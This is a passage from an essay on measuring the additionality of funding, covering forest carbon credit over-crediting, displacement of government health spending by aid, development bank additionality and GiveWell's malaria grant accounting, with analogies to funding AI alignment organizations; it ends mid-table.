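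Of the 44 projects, 36 lost less forest than their comparison areas and eight lost more. The reduction was statistically significant for 12 of the 42 projects with more than one estimate. The extra loss was significant for only one of the eight.

Over-crediting means issuing more credits than a project's real effect justifies. Together, the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). The average ratio for individual projects was 4.1. This average is lower partly because it leaves out projects with no estimated benefit, but mostly because a few very large projects that claimed far too much raise the combined figure. Without the nine biggest issuers, the combined figure falls to about 4. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, achieved more than they claimed.

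Five of the six evaluations share authors with the synthesis, so the synthesis is less independent than readers might assume from the count of six. Tang and colleagues, who wrote the other evaluation, found that only 19% of projects had a measurable impact, according to iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre that took part.

Swinfield and colleagues then looked for the causes. They had full data for 17 projects, which had claimed to prevent the loss of 0.95% of their forest a year, against 0.18% by matching. They replaced one ingredient of the matched estimate at a time with the developers' version and recorded how much of the gap each one explained:

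- Satellite maps of the project land explained about 2%.
- The choice of reference area explained 57%. These areas were easier to reach than the projects and had less forest to begin with. A project in Peru was on average 25.5 hours' travel from the nearest town with a healthcare facility, and its reference area 13.8 hours.
- Satellite maps of the reference areas reduced the gap by 37%, because developers' maps appeared to detect less clearing.
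- The remaining 78% came from the models that turned past clearing into a forecast.

The split is rough because developers rarely published deforestation rates for their reference areas, so Swinfield and colleagues had to infer them. With so few projects, most of the individual steps were also not statistically significant.

They also tested the objection about satellites. In 36 project areas, the public map they used showed a median forest loss of 0.26% a year, against 0.17% in the developers' own figures, so it was not missing clearing that the developers had seen. But the 2023 study used a different map, so this test doesn't settle whether Mitchard and colleagues were right to criticise that one.

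Developers could also choose among several approved forecasting methods. Swinfield and colleagues found that, for most projects, another approved method or different settings for the one used would have given a more credible forecast. Both the developer and the certifier earned more when a project issued more credits.

### Could a hidden factor explain the gap?

Matching accounts only for things researchers can measure. If developers put projects where they knew of a new threat, such as a land dispute or a planned plantation, the matched forest would have been at less risk than the project's forest, and matching would understate how much forest the projects saved.

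Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, calculated how strong a hidden factor would need to be to explain the over-crediting. The 23 projects with official claims together claimed 3.9 times the savings that matching supported. The strongest factor the researchers could measure was accessibility, or travel time to the nearest town. With no hidden factor, five of the 23 projects had saved at least as much as they claimed. A hidden factor as strong as accessibility would raise that to 10, and one twice as strong would raise it to 15.

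The paper's title is a little too confident, since a hidden factor twice as strong as accessibility would explain the claims of most of the projects. But nobody has identified a factor that strong, and even one three times as strong as accessibility would leave the claims of six projects unexplained.

### Results for other kinds of credit

Probst and colleagues collected 14 studies of 2,346 credited projects, which together covered about a fifth of all credits ever issued. For each project type, they estimated the share of credits that represented real cuts:

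| Project type | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, the waste gas from refrigerant factories | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial greenhouse gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | 0% |
| Improved management of US forests | 0% |

In total, 812 million of the 972 million credits probably did not represent real cuts. The two zeros mean the studies found no statistically significant effect, so a small real effect is still possible. The 25% for deforestation is higher than Swinfield's figure of about one-eleventh and comes from only three studies, two by West's group averaging 8% and one by Guizar-Coutiño's group averaging 42%.

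The US forest projects failed in a different way from the tropical ones. Their rules often set the baseline at the average carbon stored in similar forest in the region, so developers couldn't invent their own. But the landowners who joined had been cutting less than average for decades, so they could earn credits without changing anything. An objective baseline still produces false credits if the people who sign up already do better than it.

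One of the cookstove studies, a randomised trial in India, assigned 187 households either to receive an efficient stove or to go without. The stoves did not significantly reduce firewood use, and 40% of the households that received one kept using their old stove as well.

Another 51 studies examined similar work by organisations that issued no credits and so had no reason to inflate a baseline. Most were about forests, and their results varied widely. Some schemes protected forest that was not at risk, signed up people who had no plans to clear their land, or did nothing when participants broke the rules. Removing the incentive to exaggerate the baseline would therefore not guarantee that a payment changes anything.

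### Updating the baseline while the project runs

A dynamic baseline is updated during the project with data from comparison land. With one, the developer in the synthetic control example would earn credits for 10 hectares instead of 90 in year 4, and nobody would need to predict the fall in clearing.

The drawback is that developers can't know in advance how many credits a given result will earn, which makes it harder to raise money. Comparison land can also become unsuitable over a long project, and West and colleagues warn that someone could damage it on purpose to make the project look better.

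The market has so far adopted a partial version. Under Verra's new method, VM0048, and a separate standard, ART TREES, the forecast is based on the average rate of forest loss across a region or country over the previous five or six years. Independent data providers do the calculation, and developers no longer choose a reference area. Verra has also cut the life of a forecast from ten years to six, according to Calyx Global.

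Swinfield and colleagues welcome these changes but think they are not enough, because the new rules still use past forest loss to predict future loss. In regions without projects, actual loss has differed from such predictions by as much as 100%. Governments may also be more willing to join when they expect clearing to fall anyway, which is the US forest problem on a larger scale. VM0048 still lets individual projects use the kind of modelling that caused problems before.

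One recommendation is to issue credits only after comparing each project with similar unprotected land. Certifiers already use this approach in some rules for tree planting and forest management. Estimates for single projects would remain uncertain, so buyers could spread their money over many projects or count only part of each credit. Projects would also earn far fewer credits, so each credit would have to cost more.

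### What the method needs

An alignment funder that compares its grantees with the organizations it refused would be using the same method as the forest studies. If the refused organizations also grew because funding for the field rose sharply, a grantee's growth is weak evidence that the grant had an effect.

The forest studies could do this well because they had many areas to compare. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues had up to seven candidate squares for each square they needed to match, and still dropped ten projects. There are few alignment organizations, and they differ in size, age and subject. A donor might find two or three that resemble an applicant, and a synthetic control built from so few would be at least as fragile as the Colombian one, which changed sign when Mitchard and colleagues removed a filter.

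The comparison organizations would also have to be unaffected by the grant. Forest researchers exclude land next to a project for this reason, but alignment organizations are harder to separate because they hire from the same small pool of people. If a grant moves two researchers from one organization to another, a donor who compares the changes in their staff numbers will see a difference of four, although the field has gained no researchers.

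Satellites measure forest clearing the same way inside and outside a project. A donor could compare organizations' income and staff numbers nearly as consistently, and so get a rough idea of whether a grant left one of them with more money and people. But alignment has no agreed measure of research results, so the donor could not use the same comparison to tell whether the grant changed those results.

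## Health aid to governments and where the money ends up

Forest credits pay for a specific piece of land, and satellites show what happened to it. Health aid is harder to follow because it often goes to a government that already pays for clinics out of taxes and can spend that tax money on something else.

Suppose a small country's finance ministry has $50 million and prefers to spend 40% of its budget on clinics and the rest on roads. A donor gives it $10 million for clinics.

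| | Without the grant | With the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics, from the ministry's own money | $20 million | $14 million |
| Clinics, from the donor | $0 | $10 million |
| Clinics in total | $20 million | $24 million |
| Roads | $30 million | $36 million |
| Whole budget | $50 million | $60 million |

An auditor who traces the donor's dollars will find that the receipts are all genuine and that the money paid nurses and bought medicine. But the donor has in effect paid for roads as well as clinics, because clinics have only $4 million more than they would have had without the aid, and roads have $6 million more.

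This is fungibility inside a recipient's budget, and aid researchers call the $6 million displacement.

### Looking for displacement in national accounts

To estimate the "without" column, economists look at many countries over many years and ask whether governments spend less of their own money on health when they receive more health aid. They first estimate what each government spent itself:

own health spending = total government health spending − health aid given to the government.

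They then fit an equation such as

own health spending = β × aid to the government + other factors + a constant for each country.

The other factors include national income and the size of the government. The constant accounts for permanent differences between countries. If β is 0, aid displaces nothing, and if it is −1, aid displaces its full value. In the example, β is −0.6.

In *Public financing of health in developing countries*, Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010) fitted an equation of this kind to data from 111 countries from 1995 to 2006. For each extra dollar of health aid, governments spent 43 cents less of their own money on health according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) data, and 46 cents less according to World Health Organization (WHO) data. Each year's spending also depends on the previous year's, so a cut carries over into later years. Including this effect raised the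 estimated reductions to $1.01 and $1.14, respectively.

If a government spends 43 cents less of its own money on health for each dollar of aid, a donor has to give about $1.75 to add $1 to total health spending. If it spends at least $1.01 less, no amount of aid would add anything. Governments' own health spending roughly doubled over the period, so these figures measure how much less they spent than they would have without the aid.

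Each dollar of aid to non-governmental groups, by contrast, was associated with 58 cents to $1.72 more government health spending. Lu and colleagues could not explain how aid would cause this increase. Something else, such as a new national health plan, may attract charities and government money at the same time. If so, the estimate includes more than the effect of aid, which is a reason for caution about the first result too.

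### Missing figures, outliers and cause

The data were poor. Lu and colleagues treated 35% of the WHO figures as missing, including 44% of those for low-income countries. They filled the gaps with statistical estimates. The correlation between the figures reported to the WHO and to the IMF was only 0.65. They could trace $5.7 billion of the $19 billion in health aid in 2006 to particular countries.

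In May 2012 Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid of Stanford published *Does Development Assistance for Health Really Displace Government Health Spending?*, which argued that Lu's result disappeared when a few outliers were removed. They withdrew the essay within two months, explaining in *Retraction* (2012) that they had described a model with a constant for each country but reported results from a model without those constants. With the constants included, their estimates were similar to Lu's in size and significance.

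In *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, Batniji and Bendavid (2013) raised a narrower objection that has held up, which is that the pattern differs greatly between countries. Some governments seem to cut their own health spending as aid rises, while others leave it alone or increase it. Bad data could explain part of this variation. Lu and colleagues had also warned against drawing strong conclusions about any one country.

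The economist David Roodman raised a more serious problem. Donors may give more to governments that spend little on health, which would produce the same correlation even if aid displaced nothing. Lu and colleagues had tried to rule this out with a method that uses past data to isolate changes in aid that current spending did not cause. Roodman, who wrote a popular program for the method, reran their analysis. His paper *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (Center for Global Development, 2012) explains that they had used so many of these past figures that the standard check on the figures' validity became weak. When he used fewer, the figures began to fail the check.

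Roodman accepted that the correlation might be real but thought its cause was unproven. Full displacement also seemed implausible, because it would mean that PEPFAR, the large US HIV programme, had put no extra people on treatment.

In *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed*, Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013) stood by the estimate of 46 cents, with a 95% confidence interval of 24 to 67. They agreed that nobody had good data on where the displaced money went. Two of them had worked on the 2010 study.

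### Aid that never enters the budget

Another objection concerns the subtraction at the start of the method. Suppose the donor in the example builds a $10 million hospital itself, and the government's accounts still show $20 million for clinics, all of it the ministry's own money. A researcher who thinks the donor's $10 million passed through those accounts will subtract it and conclude that the ministry spent only $10 million of its own. The ministry will appear to have cut its spending by a dollar for every dollar of aid, although it cut nothing.

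Lu and colleagues separated aid to governments from aid to non-governmental groups, which removes some of this error. But where donors had not recorded the route, Lu and colleagues assumed that the money went to the government. They reported that treating aid with no recorded route separately did not change their findings. Even aid meant for a government can bypass its budget, for example when a donor hires foreign advisers to work in a ministry.

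Van de Sijpe (2013), in *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, split health and education aid by type, used this kind of technical assistance as a stand-in for off-budget aid, and found that it displaced little or nothing. Van de Sijpe also reworked Lu's data under a range of assumptions about how much aid was off-budget, and described the results in *Fungibility and off-budget aid*, a post for the Oxford research centre CSAE. Under plausible assumptions, displacement was often modest or zero, even in the long run. Figures for several countries suggested that off-budget aid was often more than half the total.

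The estimate of full displacement is fragile, but the figure proposed to replace it depends on assumptions about money that few governments recorded. Other researchers continued to find that a dollar of aid displaced nearly a dollar of governments' own spending.

### The estimates in 2026

Newer data suggest a smaller effect. *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (Federspiel and Borghi, 2026) covers 105 countries from 2005 to 2019. When health aid through the government rose by 1%, the government's own health spending, relative to the size of the economy, fell by 0.026% the next year. The study found no such fall for aid that went through charities or companies.

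At the average levels in Federspiel and Borghi's data, 0.026% is roughly 16 cents per dollar of aid. In their model, about 70% of any change in spending carries over to the next year, so a lasting extra dollar of aid would eventually displace around 50 cents. That is about half of Lu's long-run estimate, but more than Federspiel and Borghi's word "modest" might suggest. The result disappeared when they measured aid and spending per person.

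They also found signs that patients paid slightly less out of their own pockets when health aid rose, which is another kind of displacement. A donor who counted only the clinics' income would miss this benefit.

### What governments did when the aid stopped

In January 2025 the United States paused its foreign aid, and in March it cancelled 83% of its aid contracts. Aoyagi (2026), in *Aid Is Falling Fast. What Can African Countries Do?*, estimated that bilateral aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell by about 26% that year. If losing aid reversed displacement to the same degree that receiving aid caused it, finance ministries would have moved money back into health.

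The Center for Global Development's *Aid Cuts Are Not Leading to Reforms in Sub-Saharan Africa* covers the budgets of 18 countries that relied heavily on US aid. Twelve governments acknowledged the cuts or a wider fall in donor support, but only two proposed raising revenue to replace the money. Tanzania raised taxes on goods such as alcohol and imported vehicles, and Sierra Leone gave no specific measures. None of the 18 moved money from lower priorities to protect health. Budget documents can miss changes that governments make during the year, and some governments may have been waiting to see whether the aid would return.

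Nigeria and South Africa, which were not among the 18, did more. Nigeria set aside about $200 million in its 2025 budget to fill gaps, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria's Health Sovereignty Begins With Funding and Accountability* (2026), and South Africa put budget money into its HIV services. *How African governments responded to the 2025 Aid shock* (Bedasso, 2026) tracked 442 government actions and found the weakest response in the countries that depended most on aid, mainly because they had little spare money and less capacity to plan. To cover a 25% cut in aid, low-income countries would have to raise government spending by 11.3% on average, and middle-income countries by 0.1%, according to Founders Pledge's *Aid isn't dead—it just needs to get smarter*.

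The 2025 budgets are consistent with two explanations. The aid may have been additional all along, so there was no displaced money to bring back. Or the ministry in the example may have committed its $6 million to road contracts that it can't easily undo when the donor leaves.

Dieleman and Hanlon (2014), in *Measuring the Displacement and Replacement of Government Health Expenditure*, tried to separate the effects of rising and falling aid in 119 countries. Rising aid displaced government spending. For falling aid, the confidence interval ran from −0.67 to 1.17 per dollar, so governments could have replaced most of the lost money or made further cuts.

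The US now wants recipients to promise their own money in advance. Its new agreements require governments to pay a growing share as US funding falls. *By 2030, US To Cut Health Funding To 18 Countries By 59%* (Cullinan, 2026) reports on an analysis of these agreements, with the cut measured from the level before 2025. KFF's *Assessing Co-Financing Requirements in the America First Global Health Strategy MOU Countries* (2026) finds that the requirements add substantially to what the Global Fund, another large health donor, already demands. Federspiel and Borghi suggest such requirements as a remedy for displacement, but warn about the strain when several donors each insist on money for their own priority. Private donors, including GiveWell, have filled some of the gaps.

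### Why money often stays where a donor puts it

A government that treated aid like any other income would spread it across its whole budget, as the ministry in the example did. African governments pledged in 2001 to spend 15% of their budgets on health. A government that met that target and treated health aid this way would leave 15 cents of each aid dollar in health and move 85 cents elsewhere.

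But most estimates of displacement are lower than that. Batniji and Bendavid point out that the same is true within the United States, where state and local governments displace between 10 and 75 cents of each dollar they receive from a higher level of government. Economists call this the flypaper effect because the money sticks where it lands.

One reason displacement varies is that a government can only withdraw money it was already spending. *The Fungibility of Aid Earmarked for HIV/AIDS Control Programs* (2012) reports no fungibility in 52 countries between 2003 and 2009, and many poor countries had spent little on HIV treatment before donors arrived. Batniji and Bendavid suggest more generally that aid displaces less government spending when it extends a programme than when it duplicates one.

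Some aid also adds to health spending because the finance ministry doesn't know about it. Agreement with the government may help too. Sweeney et al. studied sector-wide approaches, in which donors support a shared health plan and place fewer restrictions on their money. They expected this aid to displace more of the government's own health spending because governments had more freedom, but found signs that it displaced less.

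Displacement may not be a loss. In *Should we worry about fungibility of health aid?*, the development economist Owen Barder doubted that it was a problem that needed solving. Batniji and Bendavid cite one study in which displaced aid did as well as aid that was not displaced, judged by growth, spending that helps the poor and infant deaths. It matters whether a ministry spends the freed money on a water treatment plant or on new cars for the cabinet.

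### Earmarking a grant to one alignment project

Suppose an alignment organization expects $4 million next year, and a donor offers $600,000 that must go to a project on detecting deceptive AI models. The donor asks for the organization's complete budget with the grant and without it.

| | Donor refuses | Donor pays |
|---|---|---|
| Deception project | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Other research | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
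| Training newcomers | $0.6 million | $0.8 million |
| Added to savings | $0.4 million | $0.6 million |
| Total | $4.0 million | $4.6 million |

The organization can truthfully report that it spent the whole $600,000 on the deception project, but only a third of the difference between the columns is extra work on deception. The donor should judge the grant by the whole difference, including the training and the savings.

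The condition does not constrain the organization here, because it would have spent $1 million on the project anyway. An earmarked grant of $1.5 million would force it to spend at least $500,000 more. A smaller grant would add its full amount to a project on which the organization would otherwise have spent nothing, as in the HIV case. The donor cannot count on the grant going unnoticed, since the director of a small nonprofit knows about every grant.

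The totals also reveal any crowding out, because they would differ by less than $600,000 if another funder gave less.

The applicant fills in both columns, so the donor has to check the first against plans the organization has shown to other people. What happens when the grant ends is weaker evidence than it looks, because an organization that used the freed money to hire permanent trainers may close the deception project when the donor leaves, even if it would originally have paid for most of the project itself.

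## Development banks and investments the market might have made

Just as health aid can displace a government's own spending, development finance institutions, or development banks, can displace private investors. These public bodies lend to companies in poorer countries or buy shares in them, mostly on commercial terms, and expect to get their money back. Examples include British International Investment, which the UK government owns, and the World Bank's International Finance Corporation (IFC). Together the world's development banks invest about $90 billion a year.

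Governments ask their development banks to show that private investors would not have made the same deals. They also hope the banks' billions will attract trillions of private money, which can't happen if the banks only replace private investors.

### Why the banks don't know

Development banks mostly wait for companies to come to them. A company may negotiate with a development bank and several private lenders at once, and it doesn't have to tell any of them about the others. It may not know whether any private lender would agree, because it can approach the development bank before it has tried them all. Even at market prices, it may prefer the development bank because the bank's involvement gives it some political protection. Development banks also tend to pay their investment staff according to the volume and returns of their deals, which draws the staff towards projects that private investors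 like.

A development bank could find out whether its deals would have happened without it by refusing some good ones at random and seeing which went ahead. Nobody is likely to run that experiment, because the average deal at European development banks is about $9 million and both sides spend heavily before anyone decides. But researchers can randomise small grants.

### A simulation with a known answer

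Carter, Van de Sijpe and Calel (2021), in *The Elusive Quest for Additionality*, asked whether statistics could settle the matter instead. Van de Sijpe had studied off-budget health aid, and Calel the Indian wind farms. They invented investment data in which they knew the bank's true effect, and then checked which methods recovered it:

1. Each of 90 countries produces 50 possible projects in each of 20 periods. Part of a project's expected return shows in facts such as its sector and its managers' record. Only investors can see the rest.
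2. The development bank chooses first. It picks at random among projects whose returns fall within its range, until its budget runs out.
3. Private investors fund every remaining project whose return is above their minimum.

The bank adds nothing if it considers only projects above the private minimum, whereas every investment it makes is additional if it considers only projects below that minimum.

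The simplest method is to compare countries and estimate how much higher total investment is for each extra dollar from the bank. The estimate should be 0 for a bank that adds nothing and 1 for a bank that is fully additional, but it isn't. To see why, suppose two countries have 50 projects each, and the bank funds a tenth of the projects in its range.

| | Country with many good projects | Country with few |
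|---|---|---|
| Projects private investors would fund | 40 | 10 |
| **Bank that adds nothing:** projects it funds | 4 | 1 |
| Total projects funded | 40 | 10 |
| **Fully additional bank:** projects it funds | 1 | 4 |
| Total projects funded | 41 | 14 |

The bank that adds nothing funds three more projects in the first country than in the second, and total investment there is higher by 30 projects, so the bank appears to create ten projects for each one it funds. The fully additional bank funds three more projects in the second country, where the total is lower by 27, so it appears to destroy nine projects for each one it funds. These results arise because the first bank is drawn to the same good projects as private investors, while the fully additional bank goes where private investors don't.

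Carter and colleagues created 1,000 sets of data for each kind of bank. These are the average estimates:

| What the researcher knows about the quality of each country's projects | True effect 0 | True effect 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.50 | −2.36 |
| A rough measure | 2.00 | −0.51 |
| A better measure | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| The exact average of what outsiders can see | 0.21 | 0.75 |

With the better measure, the bank that adds nothing looks fully additional, while the fully additional bank looks mostly useless. A researcher with real data would not know which column applied.

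### Methods that try to remove the bias

Comparing each country with itself over time, as the health aid studies did, barely helps here, because a country's supply of good projects changes from year to year. The estimates were 3.03 when the true effect was 0 and −1.79 when it was 1.

Another method uses changes in the banks' budgets. Suppose the UK gives its bank more money for reasons unrelated to conditions in Kenya, a country the bank has always favoured. The bank will then invest more in Kenya, and a researcher can look at what happens to total investment there.

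But a development bank's total spending partly depends on the projects it finds. If Kenya booms, the UK's bank invests more in Kenya and so more overall, and the researcher mistakes this extra spending for an increase decided in London. When the simulated banks concentrated on favourite countries, the method estimated an effect of 0.12 to 0.39, although the true effect was 0.

The method also failed when the banks' total budget shrank steadily for outside reasons. Countries that began with many good projects lost the most bank money, and their supply of projects was also the most likely to get worse. Bank money and total investment therefore fell together, although neither caused the other, and the median estimate was 8.43 instead of the correct 0.

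A third approach, system GMM, relies on past data, as Lu and colleagues did for health aid. It goes wrong for a similar reason, because a country's good or bad conditions last for years and affect both past and current investment.

The simulation does not show how large the errors are in real studies. In an earlier version of *The Elusive Quest for Additionality* (2018), Carter and colleagues warned against reading it that way, because they could not say which settings were closest to reality. They were also more hopeful then about using budget changes, and suggested studying what happened after governments gave their banks large amounts of new capital. By 2021 they doubted that this would be enough, since a bank with new money still has to wait for suitable projects.

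Carter had by then joined the UK's development bank, which clearly stood to benefit from the conclusion that nobody can measure its additionality. However, the code is public, and readers can check the two-country example themselves.

Some real studies report large effects. A 2026 evidence review for the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs cites an estimate that development banks owned by groups of countries attract about seven dollars of bank credit over three years for each dollar they invest. Carter and colleagues discuss a study of this kind by Chiara Broccolini and others, which controls for anything that affects a whole country or industry in a given year. That comparison is stricter than the simple ones in the simulation, but a boom in, say, Kenyan solar power could still look like the effect of a bank that invested in it.

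### Why resemblance and testimony prove little

Researchers could instead look at individual deals, using each deal's visible features to estimate how likely it was to have a private funder, and call the bank's deal additional if the chance was below half. Carter and colleagues tried this on 1,200 simulated deals by a bank that added nothing, and the method classed 73% of them as additional. The bank was rich enough to take most of the projects in its range before private investors could, which left few deals of that kind with a private funder. The method therefore underestimated how often private investors would have funded these projects without the bank.

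A development bank's deals can look just like private ones and still be additional, because private investors who have met the managers may have turned the deals down over problems that outsiders can't see.

A list of the projects that the bank turned down would help in estimating what private investors would have funded without it. Suppose the bank considers 100 similar projects and funds 50, and private investors later fund 25 of the other 50. Without the bank, private investors would have funded between 25 and 75 of the 100, depending on how many of the bank's 50 they would have funded. Carter and colleagues treat 50% as the best guess of the chance that private investors would fund a project of this type. That is a good guess for the bank's own deals only if the bank didn't choose them for reasons that also matter to private investors.

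People involved in a deal can say what would have happened, but they have reasons to get it wrong:

- Entrepreneurs tend to think that their projects would appeal to any investor. They may also guess that the evaluator wants to hear that the bank was essential.
- Private investors who see a successful project may claim that they would have funded it.
- The bank's deal team knows the most, and its pay may depend on closing the deal.

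Unusual loan terms are also weak evidence of additionality. A development bank may offer a 15-year loan where local lenders offer only five, but the company might have managed with five. Charging more than private lenders doesn't prove it either, because the company may be paying extra for political protection.

### When one public bank replaces another

Suppose banks A and B each invest $50 million a year in projects that private investors won't touch, and either would have funded any one deal if the other had not. Together they still raise total investment by $100 million a year, so both are additional even though neither determines whether a particular deal happens. Carter and colleagues argue that a government deciding whether to give its bank more money should ask whether the bank displaces private investors, and mostly ignore which public bank did which deal.

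This works because B has a limited budget. If B takes over a $5 million deal from A, it has to give up another deal of the same kind. The argument weakens when suitable projects run short. For example, if only $70 million worth of suitable projects exist, B would invest its $50 million without A, and A adds only $20 million.

### Putting a probability on a deal

Since banks can't prove that a deal is additional, Carter and colleagues suggest that they estimate the probability that it is. They recommend a method called process tracing, in which an evaluator writes down in advance what evidence to expect if the deal is additional and what to expect if it isn't. The evaluator then weights each piece of evidence by how well it distinguishes the two cases.

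Suppose a bank thinks that half of the deals it sees are additional. A company produces letters from commercial lenders who turned it down. The bank believes that 60% of additional deals would come with such letters, and 20% of the others. Out of 200 deals, it would expect letters with 60 of the 100 additional deals and 20 of the other 100. So 60 of the 80 deals with letters would be additional, which raises the bank's estimate for this company's deal from 50% to 75%.

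The same calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if the deal is additional.

Here that gives odds of 1 × 3 = 3 to 1, or a 75% probability that the deal was additional. If only a fifth of the bank's deals were additional, the same letters would raise the probability to about 43%. If nearly every company claims it can't go ahead without the bank, that claim is about equally likely whether or not the deal is additional, so it barely changes the probability.

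The weights are still judgments, and investment deals leave few clues, so a careful evaluator may end up with a range such as 60–80%. But even a rough probability allows a bank to weigh additionality against other benefits. Carter and colleagues write the expected benefit of a deal as

expected benefit = Δ + πΩ,

where π is the probability that the deal is additional, Ω is the benefit that counts only if it is (such as the jobs the project creates), and Δ is what the bank improves either way (such as safer working conditions). If Δ is 2, Ω is 10 and π is 75%, the deal is worth 9.5. That beats a deal that is certainly additional but worth only 8.

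A bank that funded only projects it was certain were additional would also miss good ones. If it turned away ten projects a year that each had a 50% chance of being additional, it would lose an average of five that nobody else would fund.

### Replies, rules and what the banks disclose

In the Center for Global Development's *What to Do When You Can't Prove DFI Additionality* (2020), Charles Kenny and Todd Moss accepted that development banks usually can't prove the market wouldn't have made their investments, and argued that banks should stop trying. They proposed that banks avoid harmful projects, publish how much they invest in places and industries where private money is scarce, and set terms that drive away companies with other options. To drive those companies away, a bank could auction its support to the company that asks for the smallest subsidy, or offer slightly worse terms than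 private lenders.

Kenny and Moss also cite an evaluation of IFC's investments from 1996 to 2007, which estimated that IFC was essential to only 27% of projects. The evaluators relied on IFC's own staff and documents. Staff had reason to overstate IFC's role, so the low figure is easier to believe than a high one would have been.

British International Investment now rates its contribution on a four-point scale, using a "balance of probabilities", according to the OECD's *British International Investment's investor contribution*. Its staff first ask whether private investors have recently made similar deals in the same market, and what the company seeking investment did to raise private money. Denmark's development bank also asks its deal teams structured questions but gives a yes-or-no answer, according to the OECD's *Impact Fund Denmark's additionality assessment framework*.

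Governments that want to count these investments as foreign aid must justify each one. Under the OECD's *Converged Statistical Reporting Directives for the Creditor Reporting System* (2026), the bank must offer either finance that the market would not or non-financial help such as advice, and must also intend a development benefit that would not otherwise occur. From 2026, if a country leaves out this information and doesn't supply it when asked, the OECD can lower its aid figure. Before approving the rules, member countries weakened the requirement to "clearly demonstrate" additionality by removing the word "clearly", according to the OECD's *Private Sector Instruments* (2023).

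Remande-Guyard's *Making additionality count* (2025), a report for the campaign group Publish What You Fund, checked how banks had filled in the new forms for investments made in 2023, while the rules were still being phased in. The banks of Austria, Canada, Norway and Sweden had the most complete entries, although Canada's and Norway's left the type of additionality blank for about 15% of their investments. Belgium's and Finland's banks left the fields empty. British International Investment gave a type for 44 of 75 investments, but used its own codes, and some of its explanations stopped mid-sentence.

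Complete forms were not always informative. Sweden's bank marked all 14 of its investments as reaching "underserved geographies", and Austria's marked all 27 as offering terms unavailable on the market, so neither label helps identify which of the bank's deals are more likely to be additional. Remande-Guyard returned to the subject in July 2026 in a Publish What You Fund post titled "More boxes ticked, but is value added?"

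### When alignment organizations ask for money

Alignment organizations also ask for their grants, so the two-country example applies to them. Suppose a donor compares how much it gave each of twenty organizations with how fast each one grew. If it prefers organizations that every funder likes, they will also receive everyone else's money, and its grants will seem to cause growth even if other funders would have replaced them. If it supports only organizations that others refuse, its grants may seem to slow their growth.

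The donor can't conclude that its grants made a difference just because other funders rarely make similar ones. If it funds nearly every small group that studies deceptive AI models, few of those groups will have another funder. That is weak evidence about whether another funder would have supported them.

Making a grant that another funder would have made is less worrying when both funders share an aim, because the other funder can give its money to the next alignment organization on its list. Together, the two still add their full budgets to the field, as long as they have enough good requests to fund and would spend the freed money on alignment.

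A donor can also use the probability calculation. Suppose the donor starts with a 50% estimate that an organization depends on the grant, and the organization shows that it cancelled two planned hires the last time a funder said no. If that is three times as likely for an organization that depends on the grant as for one that doesn't, the donor can raise the estimate to 75%. But the donor should be more cautious than a development bank about accepting low odds, because a bank that displaces a private investor usually gets its money back with a profit and can invest it again, while a donor who pays for work that would have happened anyway doesn't get the money back.

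## GiveWell's malaria grants and the value of displaced money

Carter and colleagues advised development banks to estimate the probability that a deal is additional, since they can't prove that it is. GiveWell already does this for its malaria grants. When GiveWell pays for something another funder would have covered, it also estimates how much good that funder does with the money saved.

GiveWell rates health programmes by comparing them with giving cash to poor households, so a programme rated 10x does ten times as much good per dollar. In 2024 its funding bar was 10x, or 8x for a few "top charities". Two of these are Malaria Consortium, which gives young children monthly courses of antimalarial medicine during the rainy season, and the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which buys insecticide-treated bed nets. Two much larger funders, the Global Fund and the US government's President's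 Malaria Initiative (PMI), pay for the same things, so a grant from GiveWell may replace money that one of them would have spent.

### Three ways to count a government's costs

A charity seldom pays the whole cost of a health campaign. It may buy pills that government health workers then hand out. In 2011 GiveWell added up everyone's costs, including donated drugs at their market price. It knew little about how one funder's spending affects another's, and thought the simplest method would produce the smallest errors.

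From 2014 to 2016, GiveWell adjusted some of these costs. It counted only half the value of the time teachers spent giving out deworming tablets and ignored what drug companies spent on donated tablets, because that time and money would probably have done less good elsewhere. It also marked down charities that might be crowding out other funders. These adjustments were scattered across its spreadsheets and hard to find and check, so at the end of 2017 GiveWell replaced them with one method for every charity.

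It explained the change with an example. A charity spends $5,000 on pills, and this causes the government to spend $5,000 distributing them. Together they save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives.

| Method | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone's costs (2011) | $10,000 | 1,000 | $10.00 |
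| Count the government's costs at half (2014–16) | $7,500 | 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Count only the charity's costs, and subtract the lives the government would have saved anyway (since 2017) | $5,000 | 750 | $6.67 |

The 2014 method halves the government's costs because its money would have done half as much good elsewhere. The current method compares what happens with and without the charity's $5,000, which is what a donor wants to know.

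The new method also gives a charity credit for attracting other funders' money, so its estimates are only as reliable as the evidence that the charity caused those contributions. The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity, looked twice as cost-effective under the new method as it did when GiveWell counted all costs equally, because governments and drug companies paid about 60% of the costs of the programmes it supported. AMF looked 20% less cost-effective, because GiveWell thought it was displacing some other funders' money.

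### What a displaced dollar is worth

In the pill example, the government spends more because of the charity, but with malaria grants the bigger worry is that another funder spends less. Let p be the chance that another funder would have paid for the campaign, and let v be the value of what that funder does with the money instead, as a share of the campaign's value.

Give a grant that nobody else would have made a value of 1. With probability 1 − p, nobody else would have paid, so the grant causes the whole campaign, worth 1. With probability p, the campaign would have happened anyway, and the grant only frees the other funder's money for something worth v. The expected value of the grant is therefore

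value = (1 − p) + p·v.

The displaced money does no good if v is 0. If v is 1, it does as much good as the campaign, so displacement doesn't reduce the grant's impact.

GiveWell's *The fungibility question* has figures for the seasonal medicine in two places, Togo and the Nigerian state of Sokoto:

| | Sokoto | Togo |
|---|---|---|
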